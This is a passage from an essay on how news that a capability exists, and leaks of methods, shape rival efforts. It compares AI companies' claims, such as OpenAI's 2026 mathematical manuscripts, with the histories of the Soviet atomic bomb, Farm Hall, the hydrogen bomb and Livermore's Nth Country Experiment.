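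Bostrom suggests that leaks may speed up as a leader's technological advantage grows, and that a country might be unable to keep its weapons secret if they are more than about one generation ahead of its enemy's. He gives no data for this. The same could apply to AI companies, whose employees have more to talk about when an internal model is far better than anything on sale. But a company with a very valuable model also has more reason to pay for security.

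### The October 2026 manuscripts

Outsiders who cannot use a model can learn the most about it from its published outputs. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It said it had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. It also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the results.

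About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. It says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

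Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which are the majority. A missing Lean proof is not itself a bad sign. For example, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, which introduces a benchmark of open problems, describes an 18-page paper that could cite a deep theorem, while the Lean version had to prove that theorem from scratch because nobody had added it to the standard library.

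A Lean proof can also fail to match the paper it accompanies. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found such a mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, though Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

Even if every proof is correct, competitors have to take OpenAI's word for how it got them. They want to know whether one model did the work alone and how much compute it used. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland as saying that people should treat such claims as unverified until the company releases the model and others can replicate its results. OpenAI did not publish the compute used for each problem. Engadget reports that it did not publish the prompts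 either, although *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a line from one.

The three-hour average may also understate the time the model needs per result, because it leaves out attempts that produced nothing publishable. If those attempts took just as long, 4,000 attempts for 372 families would come to about 32 hours per family. That estimate could be too high, since OpenAI published only the results it considered significant and the model may have solved other problems.

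The manuscripts don't necessarily show that only the unreleased model could have done the work. thezvi quotes a user who said that agents running models already available, including Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had solved some of the problems before the release. The announcement revealed very little about what was achievable on those problems, though it may have revealed a great deal about the hardest ones. It also gave every other company a list of problems to test its own models on.

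### What rivals believe

A claim persuades a rival more if the developer would have been less likely to make it if it were false. The company in the earlier example started with p = 0.3 and never began work because its cutoff was 0.4. Suppose a competitor claims success, and would do so 90% of the time if it had succeeded and 30% of the time if it hadn't. By Bayes' rule, the claim raises p to 0.56, so the company starts work and will continue for about 1.3 years without success before it quits.

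Now suppose the industry is full of hype, so that a developer without a success would claim one 60% of the time. The same announcement, even if true, raises p only to 0.39, and the company stays out. If the claim instead passes an independent test that a false claim would pass only 3% of the time, p rises to 0.93 and the company would persist for nearly six years.

OpenAI's past claims give rivals some reason for caution. In October 2025 its staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, pointed out that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The model had found existing papers that he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. OpenAI also first claimed six First Proof solutions,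 then reduced this to five. Both corrections came quickly because outsiders could check the specific claims. A vague claim about an unreleased model could go uncorrected for much longer.

Checking is less informative when the developer chooses the examples. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on Schneier on Security, points out that Anthropic published Mythos's spectacular discoveries of software flaws but not how often the model reported flaws that weren't there. The essay calls for independent audits and for developers to disclose overall performance figures. Choosing the checkers can cause a similar problem. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel formed after OpenAI approached its members, advised companies in October 2026 not to pick in advance the mathematicians who would receive and present their results. It warned that this let a company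 borrow the experts' reputations.

The next day OpenAI announced three more results, and competitors had more reason to believe some than others. It published the proof of a geometric conjecture and an algorithm that, if correct, disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-held assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. Anyone could begin checking those two. OpenAI also said it had proved part of another Millennium problem, Yang–Mills in mathematical physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists considered it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the physicists themselves wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Until someone confirms it, the third claim is little more than an assertion, though OpenAI's record since September makes it more believable than the same claim from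 an unknown company.

### Bluffing and silence

A company might claim a capability it doesn't have to impress investors or persuade rivals that they have already lost. But the bluff, like a real success, may spur rivals on if second place is lucrative. The Navier–Stokes rumour illustrates this danger, though no one has shown that it was a bluff. OpenAI heard that others had solved the problem, then solved it before they did.

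A company that never releases its best model can keep up a bluff for longer than one that plans to sell it soon.

A company could help hide true claims about its models by spreading false ones, just as Wiener's codemakers sent gibberish to hide real messages. Ordinary hype has much the same effect, even when it isn't meant to mislead. Even accurate intelligence loses value if the recipient suspects a trick, as Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project, did with reports from his own spies.

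Outsiders can learn something when a laboratory stops publishing. When papers on fission stopped appearing, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred that American work on the subject had become secret. Bostrom points out more generally that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that it is valuable and invest more in it. A company that has always been quiet reveals less by staying quiet than one that publishes regularly and suddenly stops. A laboratory that expects to have secrets later would therefore do well to publish less now, though this would clearly be worse for everyone else.

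AI companies most consistently withhold their models' failures. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. That would let outsiders judge the model's success rate and would reveal little about how OpenAI trained it. The prompts and the compute used on each problem are more sensitive. Outsiders need them to check whether a single agent solved the solved problems in one attempt, but a rival could use them to work out how much of the success came from the model and how much from the way OpenAI ran it.

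## The Soviet bomb and what Hiroshima added to espionage

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the United States destroyed Hiroshima. This roughly fits Wiener's forecast of a few years, but the timing reflects a large leak of methods as well as the existence proof, because Soviet spies had been sending home British and American documents since 1941. Historians know roughly when Soviet leaders learned from each source and how they responded, which gives some idea of how much Hiroshima and espionage each contributed.

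*Stalin and the bomb* (Holloway, 1994) was the first comprehensive history of the Soviet bomb. David Holloway, a historian at Stanford University, interviewed several Soviet physicists. He discussed the subject again in 2018, after Russia had declassified many more documents, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview*.

### Soviet physics before the spies

In 1938 two German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus. If each split nucleus caused others to split, the chain reaction might release enormous energy, and physicists in several countries began working out the conditions for one. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, part of a strong group of physicists in Leningrad, published papers on the question in 1939 and 1940. In 1941 they calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of the right kind of uranium, but the German invasion that June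 kept them from publishing the result.

Soviet physicists had built on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee from Germany working in Birmingham, had published in a British journal. Peierls also based a 1940 memorandum with Otto Frisch on this paper, and the memorandum started the British bomb project. He later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish the paper at all. Part of the method had reached Soviet physicists through an academic journal before anyone knew whether a bomb would work.

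In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) urged the government to start military work on uranium, basing its case mostly on foreign research. That April the Radium Institute, which had reviewed proposals by Maslov and his colleagues, advised that the practical use of fission energy was still a fairly distant prospect (*Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences*, 1941, Wilson Center Digital Archive). So the Soviet Union already had people who could work on a bomb, but the officials who would have to fund it thought it unlikely to succeed.

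### Four years of good intelligence

In July 1941 a committee of six British physicists, known as MAUD, concluded that a bomb was feasible and might take two or three years. Winston Churchill approved a British project based on their report. In October Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, briefed President Roosevelt on the findings, and Roosevelt told him to explore the idea. The report reached Moscow the same month, probably through John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviet Union, but Soviet leaders did nothing with it.

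Holloway gives two reasons. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and a weapon three years away could not help stop it. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, also thought the material from Cairncross and his fellow spies was too good to be true. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's book, quotes a KGB officer who said Beria had suspected from the beginning that the material was disinformation, meant to lure the Soviet Union into spending heavily on work "which had no future".

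Suspicion that the enemy planted a spy's report weakens the report in the same way that hype weakens a company's announcement. If an official thinks a bomb has a 30% chance of being feasible, a trusted report that is right nine times out of ten raises his estimate to 79%. The same report raises it only to 43% if he thinks there is an even chance that the enemy planted it.

An academic review that shares the title of Holloway's book, *Stalin and the Bomb*, disputes this picture of Beria. It points out that he started and directed the atomic espionage himself and was the first to draw Stalin's attention to the Western plans, in early 1942. The two accounts are compatible, because collecting reports takes few resources and Beria could run spies energetically while doubting what they sent him. History Today's *Radioactive Leak* recounts that even after Stalin had approved some research, Beria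 was telling the scientists that they would all go "into the cellars" if the material proved to be a deception.

Meanwhile Flerov, the physicist who had inferred a secret American project from the lack of nuclear research in the journals, was serving in the army with no access to the intelligence. He had failed to persuade his colleagues and officials to restart nuclear research, so in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin. A review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books says it is unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the authorities recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, by which time intelligence had confirmed that the West was working on a bomb.

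Information about German research, which arrived by a different route, did help persuade Stalin to act. On 28 September 1942 he signed an order to restart uranium work. *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, gave the Academy of Sciences until 1 April 1943 to report on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. The MAUD committee had answered that question fourteen months before the order.

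Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge of the Soviet bomb project, saw the stolen documents late in 1942 and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. But nobody had yet built one, so the spies could only report what foreign scientists believed and how much their governments were spending. That was still strong evidence. In Dong's model, an uninformed player similarly learns from watching a better-informed one keep working.

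Kurchatov's new confidence did not get him many people. The Atomic Heritage Foundation puts the wartime project at about twenty physicists and a small staff. In September 1944 Kurchatov told Beria that foreigners had concentrated scientists and engineers on a scale never seen before, and that the Soviet situation remained "completely unsatisfactory" (*Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, 1944). Beria took over the project at the end of that year, and the work sped up somewhat.

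The best evidence about what intelligence could do without a demonstration comes from the spring and summer of 1945. Germany surrendered in May, so the war in Europe no longer explained the lack of Soviet effort on the bomb. That month Kurchatov and Beria asked Stalin for 400 more people at Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. In June Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist spying for the Soviet Union at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, provided a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and the approximate date of its first test. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Stalin, Beria and the foreign minister, Molotov, were well informed by then but still felt no urgency.

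Poverty does not explain why the Soviet Union had not started building a nuclear industry before Hiroshima. The war had killed 26 or 27 million of its people, but the country was just as poor in August 1945, when Stalin ordered one.

### August 1945

The Americans tested a bomb in New Mexico on 16 July, and President Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin at the Potsdam conference later that month. Witnesses disagree about how Stalin responded. Three Soviet officials who were there wrote in their memoirs that he talked of having to speed up the Soviet project. Holloway has found no good evidence of when Stalin understood that the test had succeeded, and he thinks the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August shocked Stalin.

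On 20 August Stalin signed a decree that set up a special committee on the atomic bomb and an organisation to manage the new plants. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* describes this as the point when research became a high-priority industrial effort. The following January, according to *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1946), Stalin told Kurchatov that small-scale work was a waste of time and that he should work "on a Russian scale".

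Holloway estimates that in early 1945 the whole project involved about a thousand people, or perhaps fewer. Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000:

| Work | People in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany | 200,000 |
| Prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union | over 100,000 |
| Construction | over 200,000 |
| Weapons laboratory, enrichment and plutonium plants | about 100,000 |

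Hiroshima can't have taught the physicists much, since Kurchatov had believed for nearly three years that a bomb was possible. It changed the minds of the people who controlled the labour and the money, and not only about feasibility.

The Hiroshima explosion was about three times as powerful as Soviet intelligence had predicted for the bomb the Americans were about to test, and it destroyed a city. In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway says Stalin saw the bombing as directed against the Soviet Union, partly to deprive it of gains in the Far East and partly to intimidate it over the future of Europe. In the model of the research race, Hiroshima raised the probability of success (p) and the value of success (V) at once. It also raised the danger of doing nothing, which the model leaves out.

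Short descriptions of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* differ on what Hiroshima changed for Stalin. A library catalogue says the book shows that he acted after the Americans had proved the bomb could be built. According to Publishers Weekly, the destruction of Hiroshima alerted him to the weapon's strategic importance. Beria's fear of disinformation supports the catalogue's version. Stalin's remarks, as his associates remembered them, support the magazine's, because they were mostly about what the Americans would do with the bomb. Both effects were probably real, and no document that Holloway cites separates them.

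Beria continued to have doubts. When Kurchatov's team started its first experimental reactor in December 1946, he asked how he could be sure it was running. After the 1949 test he drove to see Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had observed American tests in the Pacific for the Soviet Union in 1946, and asked whether the explosion had looked the same. Beria could check his own scientists only against an American demonstration.

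### What the stolen methods were worth

Fuchs's information mattered a great deal to the design. Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had decided to copy the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Intelligence had already shaped the research for years. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues about the spies, so he suggested promising lines of work in seminars and let them do the experiments. Some of them took this for extraordinary intuition. Kurchatov wrote to a senior official that the stolen material let the project "bypass many very labor-intensive phases". In the earlier example of a team with ten possible routes, he was ruling out the dead ends.

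However, Khariton and his colleagues verified everything themselves in case Fuchs's description was unreliable. In *Why spy?* (2015), a post and discussion on his nuclear history blog, Wellerstein says it is very hard to tell how much time the spies saved, because the Soviet scientists repeated all the work independently. He adds that most of the labour of making a bomb goes into producing the nuclear material, and that the Soviet engineers had to work out the bulk of that for themselves, although the spies supplied some information about it.

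On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, also released an official history by the physicist Henry Smyth. Groves had commissioned it to account for the project's vast spending. A 2021 review in Inference of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy argues that the Smyth Report mainly revealed how hard it was to produce the materials, and that it left out the crucial idea behind the plutonium bomb. But Soviet scientists used the report to choose between possible approaches, as The New York Review of Books notes, so it served as a hint that reached Moscow at about the same time as news of the bombing.

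Soviet officials kept looking for methods after Hiroshima had shown that an atomic bomb could work. In November 1945 they sent a physicist to Copenhagen to ask Niels Bohr, who had taken part in the American project, questions that Kurchatov had helped prepare. *Beria's Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr* (1945) reports two meetings, held under the pretext of an academic visit. The Soviet Union also took about 200 people from Germany, including specialists in uranium metal. Pavel Oleynikov, who worked at one of Russia's nuclear centres, says the Soviets did not need German help to build a bomb but that it certainly sped them up, according to The Moscow Times' *German Role in Developing Soviet Nuclear Program Revealed in Newly Released Documents* (2025).

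Carnegie Quarterly reports that, on the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. Espionage would then have saved it two to three years. This is the most useful estimate in the story, although Wellerstein's objection applies to it. It also excludes only espionage, so the Soviet Union would still have had the Smyth Report and the Germans' help.

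### The argument over "the secret"

Americans had begun arguing about this as soon as the war ended. Some held that the only secret had ever been that a bomb was possible, and that the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed it to the world. Wiener later defended this view eloquently. Wellerstein traces the argument to scientists of the late 1940s who were resisting calls for more secrecy. He says it works if one assumes that secrecy was meant to keep the bomb American forever and that technology follows from facts of nature that any scientist can discover.

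Groves and the better-informed generals did not accept either assumption. They thought a bomb depended on industrial know-how and tricks of the trade that another country would have to work hard to reinvent. They wanted secrecy to make a rival's bomb later and more expensive, and they thought a delay of a few years was worth having. Wellerstein sees some merit in both sides.

In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin collects both sides' forecasts of when the Soviets would have a bomb. He notes that people who knew more secrets generally predicted a longer wait and were generally more wrong. The table gives some of his examples.

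| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps two years | 1947 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps six years | 1951 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years | 1951 |
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | Seven to ten years at a peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
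| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1953 |

Gordin does not think the physicists won the argument. The obstacles that slowed the Soviet project were the ones Groves had named, including the shortage of uranium and the ruined heavy industry. But Groves had not counted on Stalin, who could force an impoverished country to pay for the bomb and strip factories from Central and Eastern Europe. Terror could speed up every part of the job except the physics, so an estimate based on physics came closest.

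The CIA's analysts made a different mistake. Steury explains in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) that they used the American project as a timetable for the Soviet one, without allowing for published information, espionage, German scientists, or the "incalculable advantage" of knowing that a bomb could work. Steury doesn't try to divide the credit among the four, which seems wise.

Gordin notes that none of the physicists' forecasts explicitly allowed for Soviet espionage, and by the time they were written everyone knew that the bomb worked. Szilard, Bethe and Seitz were therefore estimating how long the Soviet Union would take if it knew a bomb was possible but had no spies. Their answer, 1951, agrees with the estimate in Carnegie Quarterly, but I would not put too much weight on the agreement. Gordin shows that "five years" was a popular answer among people who meant different things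 by it, from understanding the physics to owning a stockpile, and who were still giving the same answer years later.

### Two missing dates

Holloway's history and the estimate without intelligence fill half of a simple table.

| | Hiroshima happens | No bomb is used |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet spies | 1949 | Unknown |
| No Soviet spies | 1951 or 1952 | Unknown |

The effect of the existence proof is the difference between the columns, and nobody has a credible date for the right-hand one. The nearest thing to evidence is the request of May 1945, which would have enlarged a project of about a thousand people by 40% in a year. At that rate, the project would have needed about 19 years to reach its 1951 size. The spring plans were therefore far from a crash programme, but the 19-year figure is not a forecast, because Stalin would have had other reasons to change his mind.

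How much Hiroshima added also depends on what would have happened without it. If the Americans had built a bomb and said nothing, Fuchs would have told Moscow that the test had worked, and Beria would have had to decide whether to believe him. If they had shown it only in tests, Stalin might have acted after the Pacific explosions of 1946, to which Washington invited Soviet observers, and lost about a year. Holloway believes Stalin would have wanted a bomb in any case, because he feared an American monopoly. If the Manhattan Project had failed, Kurchatov could not have cited an American success, and the Soviet bomb might have taken a very long time.

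The pace of the Soviet project also depended partly on uranium, whatever Stalin believed. In August 1945 Soviet officials didn't know where they would get enough. Groves had arranged control of 97% of the world's known supply, according to Gordin, and the Soviet Union often had to use ore containing 1% or 2% uranium while the Americans had ore of 50% or more. Prospectors didn't find large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany until 1946. Khariton recalled helping to find 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov reckoned saved a year on the first experimental reactor. That one lucky find may therefore have saved at least a third as much time as the spies did.

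The speed of the Soviet programme does not show how much the news of Hiroshima helped. Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947 and was two years late. The Americans, who began without knowing that a bomb was possible, took about three and a half years, and the Soviet crash programme took four. Gordin points out that no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did, although every later one knew that it could be done. The comparison is unfair to those countries because they had smaller economies or fewer physicists, but it suggests that an existence proof does little to shorten the work once a government has committed to it.

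### What carries over to AI

The Soviet case supports the idea that a public success can win funding that years of expert advice did not. Moscow held stolen reports for nearly four years while Kurchatov pleaded for staff, then issued a decree two weeks after Hiroshima. Similarly, an AI company's chief executive might hear the researchers' case many times but pay for the training run only when a competitor shows a result. The Soviet case also suggests that rivals trust a leaked account of success less than a demonstration they can see for themselves.

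The Soviet bomb is much weaker evidence that an existence proof is enough without a method. Stalin's scientists never had the news of Hiroshima alone, because Fuchs's description of the bomb reached them before the bombing and the Smyth Report came out within a week after. The methods and the news also depended on each other. The stolen design saved two or three years only because the Soviet state was paying for reactors, and a copied training recipe likewise saves an AI company time only if it has the chips to run it.

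The threat is the hardest part of the Soviet case to apply to AI. A rival's test score can frighten a company into spending more, but Hiroshima showed the Soviets a destroyed city, and some of their increased spending on the bomb must have been a response to that destruction. If so, the Soviet case overstates how strongly a competitor will react to news of a model it can't use.

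## Other weapons programmes that knew the answer existed

The Soviet record can't show how much the news of Hiroshima helped on its own, but other cases make it a little easier to separate knowing that a weapon works from knowing how to build one. In 1945 a group of captured German physicists heard about the bomb without having any information from spies. In the 1950s and 1960s four countries developed hydrogen bombs after the United States did, with different amounts of outside information. In 1964 an American weapons laboratory hired young physicists to find out whether they could design a bomb from public sources.

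### Eight days at Farm Hall

From July 1945 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. Most of them had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project, whose leading scientist was Werner Heisenberg. In June 1942 the project's researchers had told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb with the resources they had. Germany gave up on the weapon, though Heisenberg and others kept working towards a reactor.

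On 6 August a British officer told Otto Hahn, who had helped discover fission, that the BBC had reported an atomic bomb. Hahn announced the news at dinner, and Heisenberg replied, "I don't believe a word of the whole thing," according to German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*. He suggested that some American amateur had bluffed the authorities. About a year earlier, a contact had told him that the Americans were threatening to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden and had asked whether this was possible. Heisenberg had said no, with complete conviction. His expertise made him harder to persuade than a layman, because he had reasons to think nobody could have built such a bomb.

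The official bulletin at nine o'clock convinced them. It also gave them hints, and they were soon quoting figures for the Allied workforce from 56,000 to 180,000. Within minutes they were guessing how the Allies had produced the uranium. The chemist Paul Harteck named two possible processes, one of which the Americans had used.

Late that evening Heisenberg sketched for Hahn how the bomb might work. From a rough model, he estimated that it would need about a ton of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most readily. Bernstein and Cassidy's *Bomb Apologetics*, an annotated selection from the transcripts, points out that his own numbers gave 13 tons, more than any bomber of the time could carry. Heisenberg admitted to Hahn that he had never worked out the amount because he had never believed that anyone could get the material pure. In a lecture to his fellow prisoners on 14 August, he took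 a different approach and got a far smaller figure.

Historians disagree about what happened in those eight days. Paul Lawrence Rose argued in a 1998 book that Heisenberg had misunderstood the problem throughout the war. In Rose's account, the crude model of 6 August was how Heisenberg had thought about a bomb since 1940, and he saw his mistake only after Hiroshima.

Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present to the German Military*, re-examined the report that Heisenberg wrote for the German army in 1939 and 1940, and say Rose misread a ratio in it. The report is about reactors and contains no theory of a bomb, but they argue that Heisenberg could easily have derived one from it. It also states plainly that an explosive would need almost pure uranium-235. They think he used the crude model on 6 August because Hahn was a chemist and needed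 a simple picture.

Bernstein and Cassidy are less generous to Heisenberg. They see no convincing evidence that he did the calculation during the war, and they call it absurd to suppose that he understood more than he told Hahn. But Hahn asked him that evening why he used to quote a much smaller amount, and Heisenberg would not commit himself to either figure. Most likely, he could have done the calculation but never did, because he saw little point in working out how much material was needed when he was sure that nobody could make it.

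If that is right, Farm Hall is a fairly clear example of what an existence proof does. The news removed a belief that had made an easy calculation seem pointless, and an able theorist then did the calculation in about a week, though the news had supplied hardly any physics. If Rose is right, the news had an even larger effect, because it led Heisenberg to correct a mistake that had gone uncorrected through five years of work.

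But Heisenberg's lecture was a long way from a bomb. He had five years of uranium research behind him and access to colleagues and newspapers, and nobody tested his answer. Frisch and Peierls had made a similar estimate in Birmingham in 1940, and the Allies still needed five years and an enormous workforce to turn it into a bomb. Bernstein and Cassidy conclude that the Germans had left the hard problems "untackled and unsolved". Harteck recalled that one part of the chemistry needed about a hundred people, which he called impossible in wartime Germany.

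The calculation would have mattered more in 1940, as an argument for money. Frisch and Peierls's estimate had served as one in Britain, whereas an estimate in tons would have been a good reason to refuse. German physicists also had personal reasons not to push for a project that might fail. Erich Bagge, one of the prisoners, said that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, "all physicists would have had their heads cut off". Heisenberg said he would not have had the moral courage in 1942 to ask for 120,000 workers.

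The German physicists were explaining a failure to one another, and their explanations were partly self-serving. Within a day Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's protégé, was developing the story that the Germans had chosen on principle not to build a bomb. Bernstein and Cassidy reject this account. They think the physicists had decided that a bomb was unfeasible in wartime, partly for sound economic reasons and partly because they overestimated some of the difficulties.

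### Four countries and the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms, and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. In the standard two-stage version, a fission bomb sets off a separate fusion stage. The United States tested the first one, code-named Mike, on 1 November 1952. After that, other governments knew that such a weapon was possible, and four of them built one. The table gives each country's first two-stage test in the megaton range (equal to about a million tons of TNT or more). Britain and China had both tried less powerful two-stage devices some months earlier.

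| Country | First fission test | First megaton two-stage test | Time between the two | Time since Mike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months | 3 years |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month | 5 years |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months | 14 years 7 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months | 15 years 9 months |

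China went from its first fission test to its first hydrogen bomb test much faster than France did, but measured from Mike, the American hydrogen bomb test of 1952, the two countries finished only 14 months apart. Neither interval is a good measure of how much the news of Mike helped them. A country needs a fission bomb to set off a hydrogen bomb, so in 1952 neither France nor China could do much with the knowledge that one worked. Their later progress depended on when their theorists started and how hard their governments pushed. Chinese physicists were studying fusion weapons by the early 1960s, before China had tested a bomb of any kind, so part of China's apparent speed is a head start. In France the hydrogen bomb became urgent only in the mid-1960s, when President de Gaulle grew impatient for it.

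The countries also had different hints. An atmospheric test scatters debris around the world, and a skilled laboratory can work out something about how the bomb worked from the mixture of atoms. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Hirsch and Mathews, for *The H-Bomb* (1990), that the British had got the central idea by analysing debris the Americans had given them from the Soviet test of 1955. Britain tested a megaton bomb in 1957.

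The French had no such help. Bethe said they collected their samples on the ground in those days, which worked less well, and that it "took the French forever" to get a hydrogen bomb. Pierre Billaud, a physicist on the French programme, later wrote that a British official let slip in 1967 which line of work was the right one. One of Billaud's colleagues had already proposed it but attracted little interest. France tested its bomb the following summer. If Billaud's account is accurate, the French had known for 15 years that a hydrogen bomb was possible, but still gained a good deal from being told which of their ideas was right.

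Bethe called China's speed "a puzzle to which I have no solution". China may therefore be the country that gained the most from the existence proof with the least other help, but it is not reliable evidence of this unless we know what else the Chinese had.

### Where the Soviet hydrogen bomb came from

The Soviet Union matched Mike in three years, and people have explained this by spies, by fallout and by the talent of Soviet physicists.

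The spy theory has the weakest case, at least for the design. Klaus Fuchs knew about the Super, the early American scheme, and attended a secret conference on it at Los Alamos in April 1946, but he left that June. In 1950 new calculations showed that the Super would not work, and the successful idea came early in 1951. In a secret 1952 history obtained by Hirsch and Mathews, Bethe wrote that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure". In the example of a team with ten possible routes, Fuchs had sent Moscow a detailed description of one that did not work.

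Fuchs's 1948 material still encouraged Kurchatov and his colleagues, who used it to propose a full hydrogen bomb programme, according to documents Russia has since published. They did this before they had tested a fission bomb, and almost two years before President Truman committed the United States to the weapon. The stolen papers were wrong about the method, but they were good evidence that the Americans took the project seriously. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and the news that he had passed on secrets helped persuade Truman to order an all-out effort that March. Each country sped up because of what it thought the other knew, although nobody had a working design.

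According to the fallout theory, the Soviets learned the key idea from the debris of the Mike test. Bethe thought the debris could "definitely" have helped them, and that they would then have needed about three years to build a bomb. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought the Soviet bomb would very probably have come much later if the Americans had not tested theirs. Vannevar Bush had urged the government to put off the Mike test, partly for this reason. He knew how much debris could reveal because he had headed the panel that reviewed the evidence from the first Soviet atomic test, which showed what type of bomb it was.

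Bethe admitted that he could not prove the theory, and Hirsch and Mathews say only that the information was there for the Soviets to use. Khariton, the head of the Soviet weapons laboratory, later denied that they had used it, saying that their analysis of fallout was not good enough at the time. He had an obvious interest in denying it. But Soviet designers had ideas of their own. In August 1953 they tested a bomb that used some fusion, and its development must have been well under way before Mike. An American committee under Bethe concluded from the fallout that it was not a true hydrogen bomb.

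Bethe's main argument against independent discovery was that the Americans had found the answer through a series of accidents, so it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Russians had done the same. He wrote this in May 1952, before the Mike test, and the argument is weaker for the years afterwards. Bethe thought the American calculations of 1950 would have led almost any scientist to abandon the whole idea. A Soviet physicist who reached the same result in 1953 or 1954 had a reason to keep looking, because he knew the Americans had solved the problem. This existence proof could have helped the Soviet programme even if Soviet chemists learned nothing from the test debris.

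The dispute remains open, and the people best placed to settle it had a stake in the answer, since the designers wanted the credit and the Americans wanted to know whom to blame.

### The Nth Country Experiment

American officials had begun to worry about how many countries would get the bomb, which they called the "Nth country problem". In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California tried to measure part of it. According to documents released by the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, the laboratory hired two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. It asked them for a credible design for a weapon powerful enough that a few would significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

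The three had never worked on weapons and had to avoid all classified information, but they could read the open literature and use the laboratory's computers. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) explains that when they wanted a test, they described it in writing, and experienced bomb designers whose names they didn't know calculated the result and sent it back. A committee supervised the work, but communicated only on paper. James Frank, the Livermore designer who edited the final report, said this was to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions", which could have told the three that they were on the right track.

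They had a rough design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later, after about three person-years of work. They then briefed the CIA, the State Department and the other weapons laboratories. Frank told them only after the briefings that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

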